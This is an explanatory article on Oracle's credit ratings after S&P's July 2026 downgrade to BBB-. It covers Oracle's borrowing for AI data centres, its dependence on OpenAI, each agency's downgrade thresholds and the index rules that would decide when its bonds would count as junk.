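# What a fall to junk would mean for Oracle after S&P's July 2026 downgrade

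## Oracle's debt, its data centres and its credit ratings

Oracle is an American software and cloud computing company, based in Austin, Texas, that first became known for its databases. Since 2025 it has borrowed very large sums to build data centres for developers of artificial intelligence, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 9 July 2026 S&P Global Ratings, which grades how likely borrowers are to repay, cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Anything lower is called junk, high yield or speculative grade, and a company whose rating drops from investment grade to junk is called a fallen angel.

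Oracle has not fallen to junk. On 2 November 2026, the other two large agencies, Moody's and Fitch, affirmed ratings one notch higher than S&P's. But Oracle owes about $130 billion and is still spending far more than it earns, and many bond funds, bond indexes and contracts have rules that depend on whether a borrower is rated investment grade or junk. The consequences of a fall would depend on those rules and on how Oracle then paid for the data centres it has already promised to build.

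### Bonds, yields and credit ratings

Large companies usually borrow by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The buyer receives a fixed rate of interest, called the coupon, and gets the face value back at maturity. According to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, Oracle sold $5 billion of thirty-year bonds in February 2026 with a coupon of 6.70%. Each $1,000 of those bonds pays $67 a year until February 2056.

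The coupon is fixed, but the price can change. If holders grow nervous and the price of a $1,000 note falls to $900, a new buyer still collects $67 a year, which is 7.4% of the $900 paid, and gains $100 at maturity. The yield is the annual return from both, so it rises when the price falls.

Even the US government pays interest, so analysts judge a company's credit risk by the spread, which is the extra yield on its bonds over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity. Spreads are usually given in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A credit default swap (CDS) is a second gauge of credit risk. It works like insurance, with the buyer paying a yearly fee and the seller covering the loss if the borrower defaults. Ranganathan, in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, a Reuters report of 4 August 2026, put the recent peak for five-year swaps on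 Oracle at 215 basis points, the highest in 18 years, against about 80 for its peers. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $215,000 a year.

Lenders also watch two figures from the company's accounts, leverage and free cash flow. Leverage is debt divided by EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which is very roughly how many years of operating profit the debt equals. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. A company with negative free cash flow has to cover the gap from savings, new debt or new shares.

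Rating agencies combine such figures with a judgement of the business to arrive at a grade. Three firms, which Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service calls the "big three", dominate the industry, and each grade on one firm's scale has an equivalent on the other two.

| S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Oracle's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | AAA | |
| AA+, AA, AA- | Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | AA+, AA, AA- | |
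| A+, A, A- | A1, A2, A3 | A+, A, A- | |
| BBB+ | Baa1 | BBB+ | |
| BBB | Baa2 | BBB | Moody's and Fitch |
| BBB- | Baa3 | BBB- | S&P |
| *Investment grade above this line* | *Junk below this line* | | |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BB+ | |
| BB | Ba2 | BB | |
| BB- | Ba3 | BB- | |
| B+, B, B- | B1, B2, B3 | B+, B, B- | |
| CCC+ and lower | Caa1 and lower | CCC+ and lower | |

Each step is a notch. A rating comes with an outlook (positive, stable or negative), which states the direction the agency thinks the rating is more likely to move over the next year or two. The agencies grade short-term debt on separate scales, which run down from A-1 at S&P, P-1 at Moody's and F1 at Fitch. The step from BBB- to BB+ matters more than the others because so many other people have written it into their rules, though on the agencies' own scales it is a notch like any other.

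### From selling software to renting out computing

For decades Oracle sold licences for database and business software and then charged customers every year for support. Lenders like that kind of revenue, because customers who run their operations on a database rarely leave and the seller needs little new equipment to keep them. It has also stopped growing. Software support brought in $19.6 billion in fiscal 2024, $19.5 billion in fiscal 2025 and $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, a close reading of the annual report. (Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May, so fiscal 2026 ended on 31 May 2026.)

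Oracle's growth is in its cloud business, which rose from 37% of revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026. Part of that business is cloud applications, which are programs customers use over the internet for work such as accounting and personnel. Their revenue rose 11% to $15.9 billion in fiscal 2026. The other part is cloud infrastructure, in which Oracle rents out computing power. Its revenue rose 77% to $18.1 billion.

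Most of the expansion is for AI developers. They need data centres full of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and many would rather rent than own them. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of further capacity under Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI data centres whose flagship campus is in Abilene, Texas. S&P's July 2026 report projected that infrastructure would grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% by fiscal 2028, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

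This is a harder business to lend to. Oracle has to secure the site, the power and usually the chips before customers start paying. The direct cost of delivering cloud and software services rose 56% in fiscal 2026 while revenue from them rose 19%, and the division's margin fell from 63% to 59%. Oracle also leases data centres for 15 to 19 years but rents out the computing inside them for five years at most. Andrew Chang, S&P's analyst for Oracle, told Reuters that this mismatch is an "absolutely key risk".

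Oracle answers such worries by pointing to its order book. Its remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue it has yet to earn, stood at $638 billion on 31 May 2026, up from $138 billion a year earlier. S&P attributes roughly half of that to OpenAI. This share is widely accepted, but it is an estimate, because Oracle's breakdown names no customers and Cape Fear Advisors found no figure in either company's statements that tied the backlog to OpenAI. To earn the revenue, Oracle must deliver capacity, much of which does not exist yet, and its customers must still be able to pay when it does.

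### What Oracle spends and what it owes

Oracle's operations generated $32.0 billion of cash in fiscal 2026. Capital expenditure rose to $55.7 billion from $21.2 billion the year before, an increase Oracle attributes mainly to data centres. Free cash flow was therefore about -$23.7 billion, compared with -$0.4 billion in fiscal 2025. Oracle still ended the year with some $20 billion more cash than it began with, because it sold $43 billion of notes and $5 billion of preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary shares.

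Oracle plans to spend even more in fiscal 2027, which runs to May 2027, with capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion. It expects customers to pay $20 billion to $25 billion of that in advance, leaving it to find around $70 billion. In its June results, Oracle (2026) said that it would raise about $40 billion during the year, half of it by selling shares, and that it expected to issue no more debt in calendar 2026. The share sale went ahead over the summer. At the start of November, however, Oracle set out to sell $10 billion of notes and another $10 billion of shares. These sales would bring the total to the planned $40 billion, but the notes would add new debt in 2026, contrary to the June forecast.

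Oracle (2026) reported that revenue rose 30% to $19.3 billion in its latest quarter, the three months to 31 August 2026. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.4 billion, and the contracted backlog was $664 billion. Operating cash flow was a record $23 billion, but free cash flow was -$5 billion.

That last figure looks mild for a company building at this pace, in large part because customers pay in advance. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle's capital expenditure for the quarter was $28.45 billion, but only $17.97 billion on its own net measure, which excludes spending covered by customer prepayments or short-term financing. Prepayments count as operating cash when they arrive, so some of the $23 billion is payment for computing that Oracle has yet to deliver.

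The gap is wider over a full year. Moody's puts free cash flow for the twelve months to 31 August at -$35 billion, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a Chinese news report. Moody's usually subtracts dividends too, which came to $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026, so its figure is not directly comparable with Oracle's.

Published totals for Oracle's debt vary even more than the cash flow figures, usually because they measure different things.

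| What the total includes | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index | $117 billion | July 2026 |
| All notes and other borrowings, at balance-sheet value | $129.5 billion | 31 May 2026 |
| The same borrowings, at the principal Oracle must repay | $130.1 billion | 31 May 2026 |
| Borrowings plus long-term operating lease liabilities | $156.2 billion | 31 May 2026 |
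| Data-centre leases that have not started, in addition to all the above | about $260 billion | 31 May 2026 |

The lowest figure, from The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, leaves out bank loans and commercial paper (short-term notes that companies sell to investors) because an index includes only bonds that meet its entry rules. The small gap between $129.5 billion and $130.1 billion arises because companies record bonds net of discounts and issue costs.

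The main difficulty is the roughly $260 billion of data-centre leases that Oracle had signed but that had not begun by the end of May. Under US accounting rules, a lease goes onto the balance sheet only when the tenant gets the use of the building. These leases are binding commitments twice the size of Oracle's $129.5 billion of borrowings, and they are not included in that figure. S&P expects them to start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029. It also takes account of $13 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for power.

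S&P most likely adds each of Oracle's leases to its leverage ratio when the lease starts, at a discounted value. PPC Land describes S&P as adding the $260 billion of leases to Oracle's debt, but the whole sum cannot be in the ratio today. Borrowings and leases together come to about $390 billion, and S&P expects leverage of roughly 4.5 times EBITDA in fiscal 2027. Oracle would need EBITDA of about $87 billion to match that ratio, and it expects total revenue of only about $90 billion. If leases do enter the ratio as they start, contracts Oracle has already signed will put upward pressure on its leverage for several years, even if it sells no more bonds.

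Leverage figures differ for similar reasons. Reuters calculated debt at 4.3 times EBITDA from Oracle's reported numbers for May, while Chang estimated 3.6 for the same month. S&P ordinarily subtracts spare cash from debt and adds share-based pay back to earnings, which probably accounts for most of the difference. On any of these methods, Oracle's ratio is far above those of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which are all below 1.

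### The downgrade of 9 July 2026

S&P had warned of a possible downgrade a year earlier, in July 2025, when it kept Oracle at BBB but changed the outlook from stable to negative. *Oracle faces negative outlook at S&P as cloud growth strains cash flow* (Investing.com, 2025) reports that S&P then expected capital expenditure of nearly $27 billion and free cash flow of about $1 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle spent twice as much, and its free cash flow was almost $25 billion below the forecast. Moody's made the same change of outlook on 28 July 2025, according to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (Investing.com, 2025).

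Oracle then announced capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, when S&P had expected $60 billion. On 9 July 2026 S&P lowered Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB- and its short-term rating, which covers commercial paper, from A-2 to A-3. S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business". It also cut its forecast for Oracle's free cash flow in fiscal 2027 from -$24 billion to nearly -$42 billion.

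Leverage was one reason for the downgrade. S&P forecast a ratio in the mid-4s for fiscal 2027, above its limit of 4 for a BBB rating. That was down from an earlier forecast of 4.8 because Oracle had sold new shares. But cash flow had deteriorated, and so had S&P's opinion of Oracle's business. In S&P's view, Oracle is exchanging a business with dependable software revenue for one that needs enormous sums up front and whose profitability outsiders can barely assess.

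That opinion centred on OpenAI. S&P reasoned that if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might be left with huge leases it could not exit, or might have to find new tenants on worse terms. S&P also pointed to new competitors in rented computing, such as SpaceX, which has decided to lease capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet. S&P would expect Oracle to fare worse in a slump than the other big cloud companies, which have more work of their own to run in their data centres and more money to get through a bad year.

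The new rating came with a stable outlook, so S&P was not signalling another cut. It expects the cash deficit to peak in fiscal 2027 and free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029. It also believes Oracle is firmly committed to staying investment grade, and cites the share sales as evidence. S&P would downgrade Oracle again if, among other things, it came to expect leverage to stay above 4.5. In a *Fortune* commentary, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) argues that S&P has been too lenient.

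### The ratings in early December 2026

No change to S&P's rating has been reported since July. On 28 November, *Credit Markets Brand Oracle And SpaceX As Junk Despite Investment-Grade Ratings* (Scott, 2026) still described Oracle as investment grade, though any further cut by S&P would have lowered its S&P rating to junk. The other two agencies reviewed Oracle on 2 November, when it announced its new notes and shares.

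| Agency | Long-term rating | Short-term rating | Outlook | Latest reported action | Notches above junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | A-3 | Stable | Downgrade, 9 July 2026 | 1 |
| Moody's | Baa2 | P-2 | Negative | Affirmed, 2 November 2026 | 2 |
| Fitch | BBB | F2 | Stable | Affirmed, 2 November 2026 | 2 |

Fitch was more optimistic. According to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), Fitch judged that Oracle's cash and securities of more than $37 billion, together with the $20 billion of new financing, should cover near-term capital spending. Fitch expects free cash flow to turn clearly positive in fiscal 2029 as Oracle works through its backlog and spends less on construction.

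Moody's is less sure. It thinks the whole AI programme, including chips and leased buildings, could cost more than $500 billion, and by its own measure Oracle's leverage is already above 4 times. Eastmoney reports that Moody's gave Oracle a negative outlook because of the size of the spending, uncertainty over how Oracle will fund it, and its dependence on OpenAI.

Oracle therefore has a split rating, meaning the agencies grade it differently. S&P rates it lowest but expects to leave that rating unchanged. Moody's rates it one notch higher and is the only one of the three leaning towards a cut.

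## How close Oracle is to a junk rating

S&P rates Oracle one notch above junk. It has published a leverage limit beyond which it could downgrade Oracle again, and it forecasts that Oracle's leverage will come very close to that limit.

### What would lead each agency to cut

According to PPC Land, S&P said in its July report that it could downgrade Oracle again if any one of three conditions is met: it comes to expect Oracle's leverage to stay above 4.5 times EBITDA, it stops believing Oracle is on a path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, or it takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry as a whole. The third condition has no number attached, so outsiders cannot calculate how close Oracle is to meeting it.

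The 4.5 limit applies to Oracle's current rating of BBB-. The limit was 4 when Oracle was rated BBB, and S&P had earlier raised that from 3.5. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a hostile analysis of Oracle's finances, quotes S&P as acknowledging that it had "loosened" the limit. A lower rating normally comes with a looser limit, so the move from 4 to 4.5 is unsurprising. The move from 3.5 to 4 is harder to defend, because S&P was allowing Oracle more debt at the same rating.

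Fitch's limits look stricter. Ranganathan reported that Fitch said in February 2026 it would take negative action if leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included. Oracle may already be past the lower figure. Reuters calculated a ratio of 4.3 for May, which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. With the same debt, Oracle would need EBITDA of about $37 billion to lower the ratio to 3.5. Fitch still affirmed the rating in November with a stable outlook. Perhaps it counts earnings more generously than Reuters did, or regards the excess as temporary. It may also have changed its limits, though Eastmoney's account of the November decision mentions no change.

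Moody's threshold for a downgrade is the hardest to determine, because news accounts of its November affirmation give no leverage figure that would lead to one. In February it said Oracle's leverage "could approach 5x temporarily" but kept the rating at Baa2, so a ratio above 4 is evidently not enough by itself to cause a downgrade.

| Agency | Leverage that could lead to a cut | Leverage on the agency's own measure | Rating after a one-notch cut |
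|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | Above 4.5, sustained | 3.6 in May 2026, with a forecast peak of 4.4 | BB+ (junk) |
| Moody's | No figure reported | Above 4 in the year to August 2026 | Baa3 (investment grade) |
| Fitch | Above 3.5, or 4 with rents, sustained | Forecast in October 2025 to approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 | BBB- (investment grade) |

In *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025), Fitch forecast that the ratio would fall after fiscal 2026, but that was before Oracle announced its much larger spending plan for fiscal 2027.

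### A margin of about 2%

Chang, the S&P analyst, told Reuters in August that he expected leverage to peak at 4.4 over the next two fiscal years. The distance from 4.4 to 4.5 is small:

- If debt matches the forecast, EBITDA has to come in only 2.2% low for the ratio to reach 4.5 (4.4 ÷ 4.5 = 0.978).
- If EBITDA matches the forecast, debt has to come in only 2.3% high (4.5 ÷ 4.4 = 1.023).
- If both go wrong together, about 1.1% on each is enough.

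Even these figures are too precise, because a forecast of "4.4" could be anything from 4.35 to 4.45 before rounding. The margin on debt could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 3.5%.

Suppose Oracle had EBITDA of $40 billion and adjusted debt of $176 billion in the peak year (these are round numbers, not S&P's figures). Its ratio of debt to EBITDA would be 4.4, and another $4 billion of debt would raise it to 4.5. In its July report, S&P lowered its forecast of Oracle's free cash flow for fiscal 2027 by about $18 billion. If Oracle had to borrow that much on top of the $176 billion, the ratio would be about 4.85.

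The timing of the leases could also use up the margin. S&P most likely counts a lease as debt once it starts, but Oracle earns nothing from the building until it has installed the chips and a customer is using them. If the chips arrive late, Oracle would have the debt but not yet the earnings. Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn who recommends selling Oracle's shares, told Reuters that investors still assume the data centres will open on time and bring in the expected profits.

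Oracle has more room than the August forecast implies, but only if it spends no more on building than S&P expected. S&P's July forecast included $20 billion of new shares, and in November Oracle set out to sell another $10 billion. In the example above, using $10 billion of equity in place of debt would lower the ratio from 4.4 to 4.15.

The limit applies to a sustained ratio, so S&P would not have to cut the rating over one bad quarter if it expected the ratio to come back down. It can also cut before the ratio crosses the limit. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, the latest ratio was 3.6 by Chang's estimate, still below the old limit of 4. The rating therefore depends on S&P's forecast, which can change overnight if Oracle announces higher spending.

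### The case for keeping Oracle at investment grade

On a 13 July call about the downgrade, which Koharki quotes, S&P said that Oracle's credit metrics are not investment grade today and that Oracle and SpaceX are "both no doubt outliers". Oracle keeps its investment-grade rating because S&P expects it to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts" and is giving it time to prove that it can.

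Taken together with S&P's other statements, the argument needs four premises:

1. Oracle's AI contracts produce a lot of cash from their third year onward.
2. OpenAI pays what it has promised.
3. Demand for the data centres outlasts the first contracts.
4. Oracle defends its rating if its finances weaken along the way.

**Cash from the third year.** Oracle pays for most of the chips and equipment before a contract starts, so it has much less left to buy once it is collecting fees. But there is very little experience to check this against. Dubitsky counts one of five flagship campuses in operation, with about 8% of the planned capacity, and S&P itself calls the unit economics of the business opaque.

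The timing is also a problem, because a contract that starts in fiscal 2028 reaches its third year in fiscal 2030, and S&P wants positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029. To meet that date, Oracle will probably have to cut construction spending as well as collect from its earlier customers. Every large new contract makes that harder. S&P attributed most of the increase in its fiscal 2027 spending forecast to more expensive components and new contracts, so Oracle's computing sales helped cause the downgrade.

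Customer prepayments make the early years look better at the expense of the later ones, because a customer who pays in advance has less to pay in years three, four and five. S&P reasonably likes prepayments because they bring Oracle's receipts closer in time to its spending. S&P's forecast of the fiscal 2027 deficit already includes their benefit.

**Payment by OpenAI.** *Oracle Client FAQs*, a note from the research firm CreditSights (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), puts OpenAI's contract at $300 billion over five years. That would be 47% of Oracle's contracted backlog in May and 45% of the larger backlog in August, which probably explains why S&P estimates OpenAI's share at roughly half and Dubitsky at about 45%. The contract averages $60 billion a year, compared with Oracle's total revenue of $67 billion in fiscal 2026. Dubitsky quotes S&P as saying that OpenAI could provide more than a third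 of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028 and a larger share by fiscal 2030.

Moody's flagged risks in Oracle's new AI contracts in September 2025 but took no rating action (Reuters, *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts*, 2025). The worry is that OpenAI cannot yet pay such bills from its own business. According to S&P, OpenAI's ability to pay depends on raising money from investors and keeping its models among the market leaders. S&P therefore also tracks what OpenAI has promised to other data-centre operators and chip makers.

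Recent news about OpenAI's fundraising is mixed. According to Dubitsky, OpenAI reportedly sought at least $30 billion in its latest round and closed it on 6 November with $11 billion, less than a fifth of its average annual payment to Oracle. But investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in the same round, so they do not appear to have given up on it. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* also reported that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing to 2027, so it cannot yet raise a very large sum that way.

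On 23 November Oracle said that it had secured all the funding it needs to fulfil the OpenAI contract. That funding would let Oracle build what OpenAI ordered, but Oracle would still be in trouble if OpenAI could not pay for the finished buildings.

Oracle's leases run 15 to 19 years, but its customer contracts last five at most. When a five-year contract ends, Oracle still owes rent for another 10 to 14 years, whether or not it finds another customer. Chang said AI demand several years from now has to be "the same or hopefully better than today" for Oracle to keep meeting its lease payments.

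If the first contracts run their full five years, the first big renewals would come around fiscal 2032. S&P says the renewal risk does not affect the industry's economics today. It could affect the rating well before 2032, though, because S&P would not wait for the renewals if it lost confidence in AI demand.

Oracle would also have fewer options than its bigger competitors, which can fill spare capacity with their own work. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, told Reuters that Oracle cannot sell the data centres or pledge them to lenders because it leases them. New competitors such as SpaceX could push down the price Oracle gets when customers renew their contracts.

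If OpenAI defaulted, all of this would happen sooner, and probably at the worst time to look for new tenants. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Microsoft had tied 45% of its future cloud growth to OpenAI. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would have capacity to fill at the same time as Oracle. According to Korean press reports cited by Dubitsky, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth in demand. If Altman is right, losing OpenAI would leave only one buyer of that size.

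**Oracle's defence of its rating** is the premise with the best evidence behind it. Oracle raised about $25 billion from shareholders between February and the end of the summer, and turned to them again in November. S&P expects it to sell more equity after 2026 if the rating comes under pressure. Dubitsky says that S&P again cited Oracle's "commitment to investment grade" in mid-November. Oracle has backed that commitment with a good deal of its shareholders' money, so Dubitsky is unfair to mock the idea that a company can keep its rating by promising to.

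A better objection is that Oracle will most need to sell shares when their price is low. The share price halved between June and 4 August, to $129. At that price Oracle has to issue about 78 million shares to raise $10 billion, twice as many as in June. If OpenAI, its largest customer, defaulted, the price would presumably fall much further, making it harder for Oracle to defend its rating by selling shares. S&P and Oracle also seem to disagree about how much more money Oracle needs. S&P said in July that it expected Oracle to raise further capital over the next two to three years, while Oracle described November's fundraising as its "final capital raise" for this round of investment.

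### The dispute over S&P's rating

Kevin Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, argues that S&P's own forecasts do not support its rating of Oracle, though he does not object to giving companies time to prove a business model. He writes that S&P expects Oracle's revenue to rise 239% and its debt 412% from fiscal 2022 to 2028, while free cash flow falls 32% and is negative from 2025 through 2027.

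Koharki's argument about interest is less convincing. S&P forecasts that interest costs will rise 271% over the same period, much less than debt, and Koharki says this can happen only if Oracle's interest rate falls substantially. On those figures, interest per dollar of debt would fall by about 28%, which would be strange for a company whose credit is getting worse. But that figure could fall for other reasons. If the debt total includes leases and the interest total leaves out some of their cost, it drops even though Oracle pays more on every new bond. Money borrowed late in a year also counts fully towards year-end debt but adds little to that year's interest. Koharki does not state how S&P defines either total, so the mismatch is worth questioning but does not show that S&P made a mistake.

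Sources also disagree about when S&P expects Oracle's free cash flow to turn positive. Koharki writes that S&P expects this in 2028. According to BondbloX, a bond-trading platform, S&P forecasts deficits of about $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and $25 billion in fiscal 2028, with free cash flow turning positive by fiscal 2029. PPC Land also gives 2029. The difference may come from mixing calendar and fiscal years, since Oracle's fiscal 2029 begins in June 2028. If the later date is right, S&P is giving Oracle even more time than Koharki thinks.

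Koharki's best point is that the rating depends on S&P's forecasts for 2028 and 2029, the years it can see least clearly. S&P called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility, said its AI business has "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors, and admitted that it keeps "playing catch up" with Oracle's spending plans. This uncertainty is worse for lenders than for shareholders, because bondholders get back only their money and interest however well Oracle does, but may lose a lot if it does badly.

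In S&P's defence, cash deficits like Oracle's are currently common in the industry. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 across all six of the largest builders of AI data centres, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If an agency treated negative cash flow as proof of junk status, it would have to downgrade some of the safest companies in the world. But those four companies have far lower leverage than Oracle, which has little room for its results to fall short of forecasts.

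Dubitsky goes much further than Koharki and argues that Oracle belongs about six notches lower, with leverage of 9.3 times. A ratio that high must include commitments well beyond Oracle's present borrowings, many of them for buildings that have not opened. Counting the cost of those buildings now, without the revenue they are meant to earn, makes Oracle look worse than it is. S&P's ratio probably leaves out each lease until it starts, which would make Oracle look better than it is. Oracle's true leverage is probably between the two ratios, and a BBB- rating therefore looks generous, though not absurd.

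### Why Moody's and Fitch held their ratings in November

Both agencies had a new reason to leave Oracle's rating unchanged on 2 November, because half of the money Oracle was raising was equity. According to Eastmoney, Moody's noted that Oracle expects the new money and its existing cash to fund construction until fiscal 2029, when it expects the business to be able to pay for itself. Moody's is less sure of the funding.

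Fitch was more willing to rely on Oracle's plans. It noted that Oracle's debts mature over a long period, the last in 2066, and that only about $10 billion is due in fiscal 2028, which it expects Oracle to refinance. It also forecast that capital expenditure would fall markedly in fiscal 2029 and 2030, and that revenue would exceed $180 billion in 2029. To meet that revenue forecast, Oracle would have to double its expected fiscal 2027 revenue in about two years. It has the contracts to do so, but much of the revenue would have to come from OpenAI, and Fitch's reasoning is open to the same doubts as S&P's.

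The affirmations make a fall look less imminent than it did in the summer. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said at the end of July that a second agency might join S&P at the lowest investment-grade rating, perhaps by the end of 2026. As of early December, neither of the other two agencies has done so. Even in July, Tyler considered a fall to junk "not immediate" but "a medium-term risk" that depends on whether Oracle can build the data centres and make money from them.

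That seems about right, though S&P could move sooner than the other two agencies. If Oracle raised its spending plans again by about as much as it did last June, S&P's forecast could pass 4.5 within a quarter. If S&P then cut its rating and the others didn't, Oracle would have one junk rating and two investment-grade ones.

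## When bond indexes would drop Oracle

If S&P alone cut Oracle to junk, the main investment-grade bond indexes would keep its bonds. Their rules combine the ratings of all three agencies, and Moody's and Fitch both rate Oracle high enough to outweigh one more cut by S&P. Depending on their rules, the indexes would drop Oracle only after two agencies rated it junk or after cuts totaling about four notches.

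A bond index is a list of bonds that meet published rules, with a running calculation of what those bonds earn. Fund managers measure their results against indexes, and some funds hold whatever is on the list. The three providers that matter most here are Bloomberg, ICE Data Indices, and S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the iBoxx family. S&P Dow Jones Indices belongs to the same group as S&P Global Ratings, but its committee sets the index rules separately and has no say in rating decisions.

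### Turning three ratings into one

Because the rating agencies often disagree, each index provider combines their ratings into a single index rating. Bloomberg uses the middle one. Its *Fixed Income Index Methodology* (2023) describes this as a "two-out-of-three" rule, since a bond needs investment-grade ratings from at least two agencies to enter an investment-grade index. In one worked example, a bond rated Ba1 (junk) by Moody's, BBB by S&P and BBB+ by Fitch gets an index rating of BBB. MSCI, which publishes some indexes jointly with Bloomberg, gives the same rule for US corporate bonds.

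If only two agencies rate a bond, Bloomberg uses the lower rating. So if either Moody's or Fitch stopped rating Oracle, a junk rating from S&P alone would be enough to remove it from Bloomberg's index.

ICE Data Indices uses the average of the three agencies' ratings to decide membership in its *ICE US Fallen Angel High Yield 10% Constrained Index*, according to the index's rule sheet. ICE Data Indices (2024) defines its "composite rating" the same way.

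To average letter ratings, an index provider converts them to numbers. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *iBoxx Global Developed Markets High Yield Index Methodology* gives AAA a score of 1 and adds 1 for each notch down, so BBB scores 9, BBB- 10, BB+ 11 and BB 12. iBoxx rounds the average to the nearest whole number, and a bond is investment grade if the result is 10 or less. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *iBoxx USD Liquid Investment Grade Index Methodology* (2026) also uses the average of the agencies' ratings.

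ICE's rule sheet gives no rounding method, so the table below assumes that ICE rounds as iBoxx does. The assumption matters only for averages between 10 and 11. If S&P cut Oracle by one more notch, Oracle's average would still be below 10, which is investment grade however ICE rounds.

### Which downgrades would count

The scores in the table are in the order S&P, Moody's, Fitch.

| Change from the ratings of early December 2026 | Scores | Middle | Average | Bloomberg | ICE and iBoxx |
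|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10/9/9 | 9 | 9.33 | Investment grade | Investment grade |
| S&P cuts one notch | 11/9/9 | 9 | 9.67 | Investment grade | Investment grade |
| All three cut one notch | 11/10/10 | 10 | 10.33 | Investment grade | Investment grade |
| S&P cuts one notch, Moody's two | 11/11/9 | 11 | 10.33 | Junk | Investment grade |
| S&P cuts two notches, Moody's and Fitch one each | 12/10/10 | 10 | 10.67 | Investment grade | Junk |
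| S&P and Fitch cut one notch each, Moody's two | 11/11/10 | 11 | 10.67 | Junk | Junk |

Under the averaging rule, ICE and iBoxx would remove Oracle after four more notches of cuts in total, whichever agencies made them. Oracle's three scores now add up to 28, and their average rounds to 11 once the total reaches 32.

Under Bloomberg's rule, three notches of cuts would be enough to remove Oracle from the index if one came from S&P and two from either Moody's or Fitch. S&P could never remove Oracle by itself, however far it cut. Under the averaging rule it could, but only by lowering Oracle four notches, to B+, while the other two agencies left their ratings unchanged. A disagreement that wide would be very unusual.

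If Moody's followed its negative outlook with a one-notch cut and S&P also cut by one notch, the scores would be 11/10/9, and all three index providers would still class Oracle as investment grade. They would do so even if Fitch cut by one notch as well.

At that point, however, another one-notch downgrade by Moody's or Fitch would make Oracle junk under both rules. Another one-notch downgrade by S&P would make it junk at ICE and iBoxx but not at Bloomberg. Moody's and Fitch's ratings are therefore a better guide than S&P's to how close Oracle is to leaving the indexes.

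In two of the cases in the table, an Oracle bond would be junk in one provider's indexes and investment grade in another's. Two funds with similar aims could then have different rules for holding it, only because they use different indexes. The split could last for months, until another agency changed its rating.

If ICE treated any average above 10 as junk, Oracle would instead leave ICE's investment-grade indexes after a one-notch cut by all three agencies, or after a one-notch cut by S&P and a two-notch cut by Moody's.

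Some smaller indexes are stricter. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Issued Corporate Bond Index Methodology* uses the lowest of the three ratings, so a one-notch downgrade by S&P would remove Oracle from that family's investment-grade indexes. This rule is an exception among the large providers, but because of it, at least one index would probably drop Oracle on the first junk rating.

### From the downgrade to the change of index

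Index providers would remove Oracle at a monthly rebalancing, when they revise their lists, rather than on the day of the downgrade. ICE rebalances on the last calendar day of the month, using information available up to the third business day before the last business day. The iBoxx investment-grade index has the same cut-off but changes after trading closes on the last business day. Bloomberg also rebalances at month-end.

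Suppose the decisive cut came in January 2027, when the last business day is Friday the 29th. ICE would remove Oracle's bonds at the end of that month if the agency announced the cut by Tuesday the 26th, but not until the end of February if the announcement came a day later. The delay could therefore range from a few days to about a month.

Investors could anticipate the removal, because S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes previews of the next iBoxx list during the month and anyone can apply the rating rules as soon as an agency acts. Even if the agency quickly reversed its downgrade, a bond that had left the iBoxx liquid investment-grade index could not return for three months.

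Bonds that leave an investment-grade index can usually enter the same provider's junk index at once. iBoxx's global junk index used to make these bonds wait three months in case the rating agencies reversed the downgrade, but its owner removed that rule in February 2021. Any Oracle dollar bond large enough for Bloomberg's main investment-grade index would also be large enough for its junk index, since the minimum amount outstanding is $300 million for the first and $150 million for the second.

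Some of Oracle's bonds would be too long for iBoxx's global junk index, which since 2012 has accepted only bonds with an expected life of 15 years or less at issue. The thirty-year bonds that Oracle sold in February 2026 would not qualify, nor would the even longer bonds it has sold. These bonds could drop out of an investment-grade index without a matching junk index to join.

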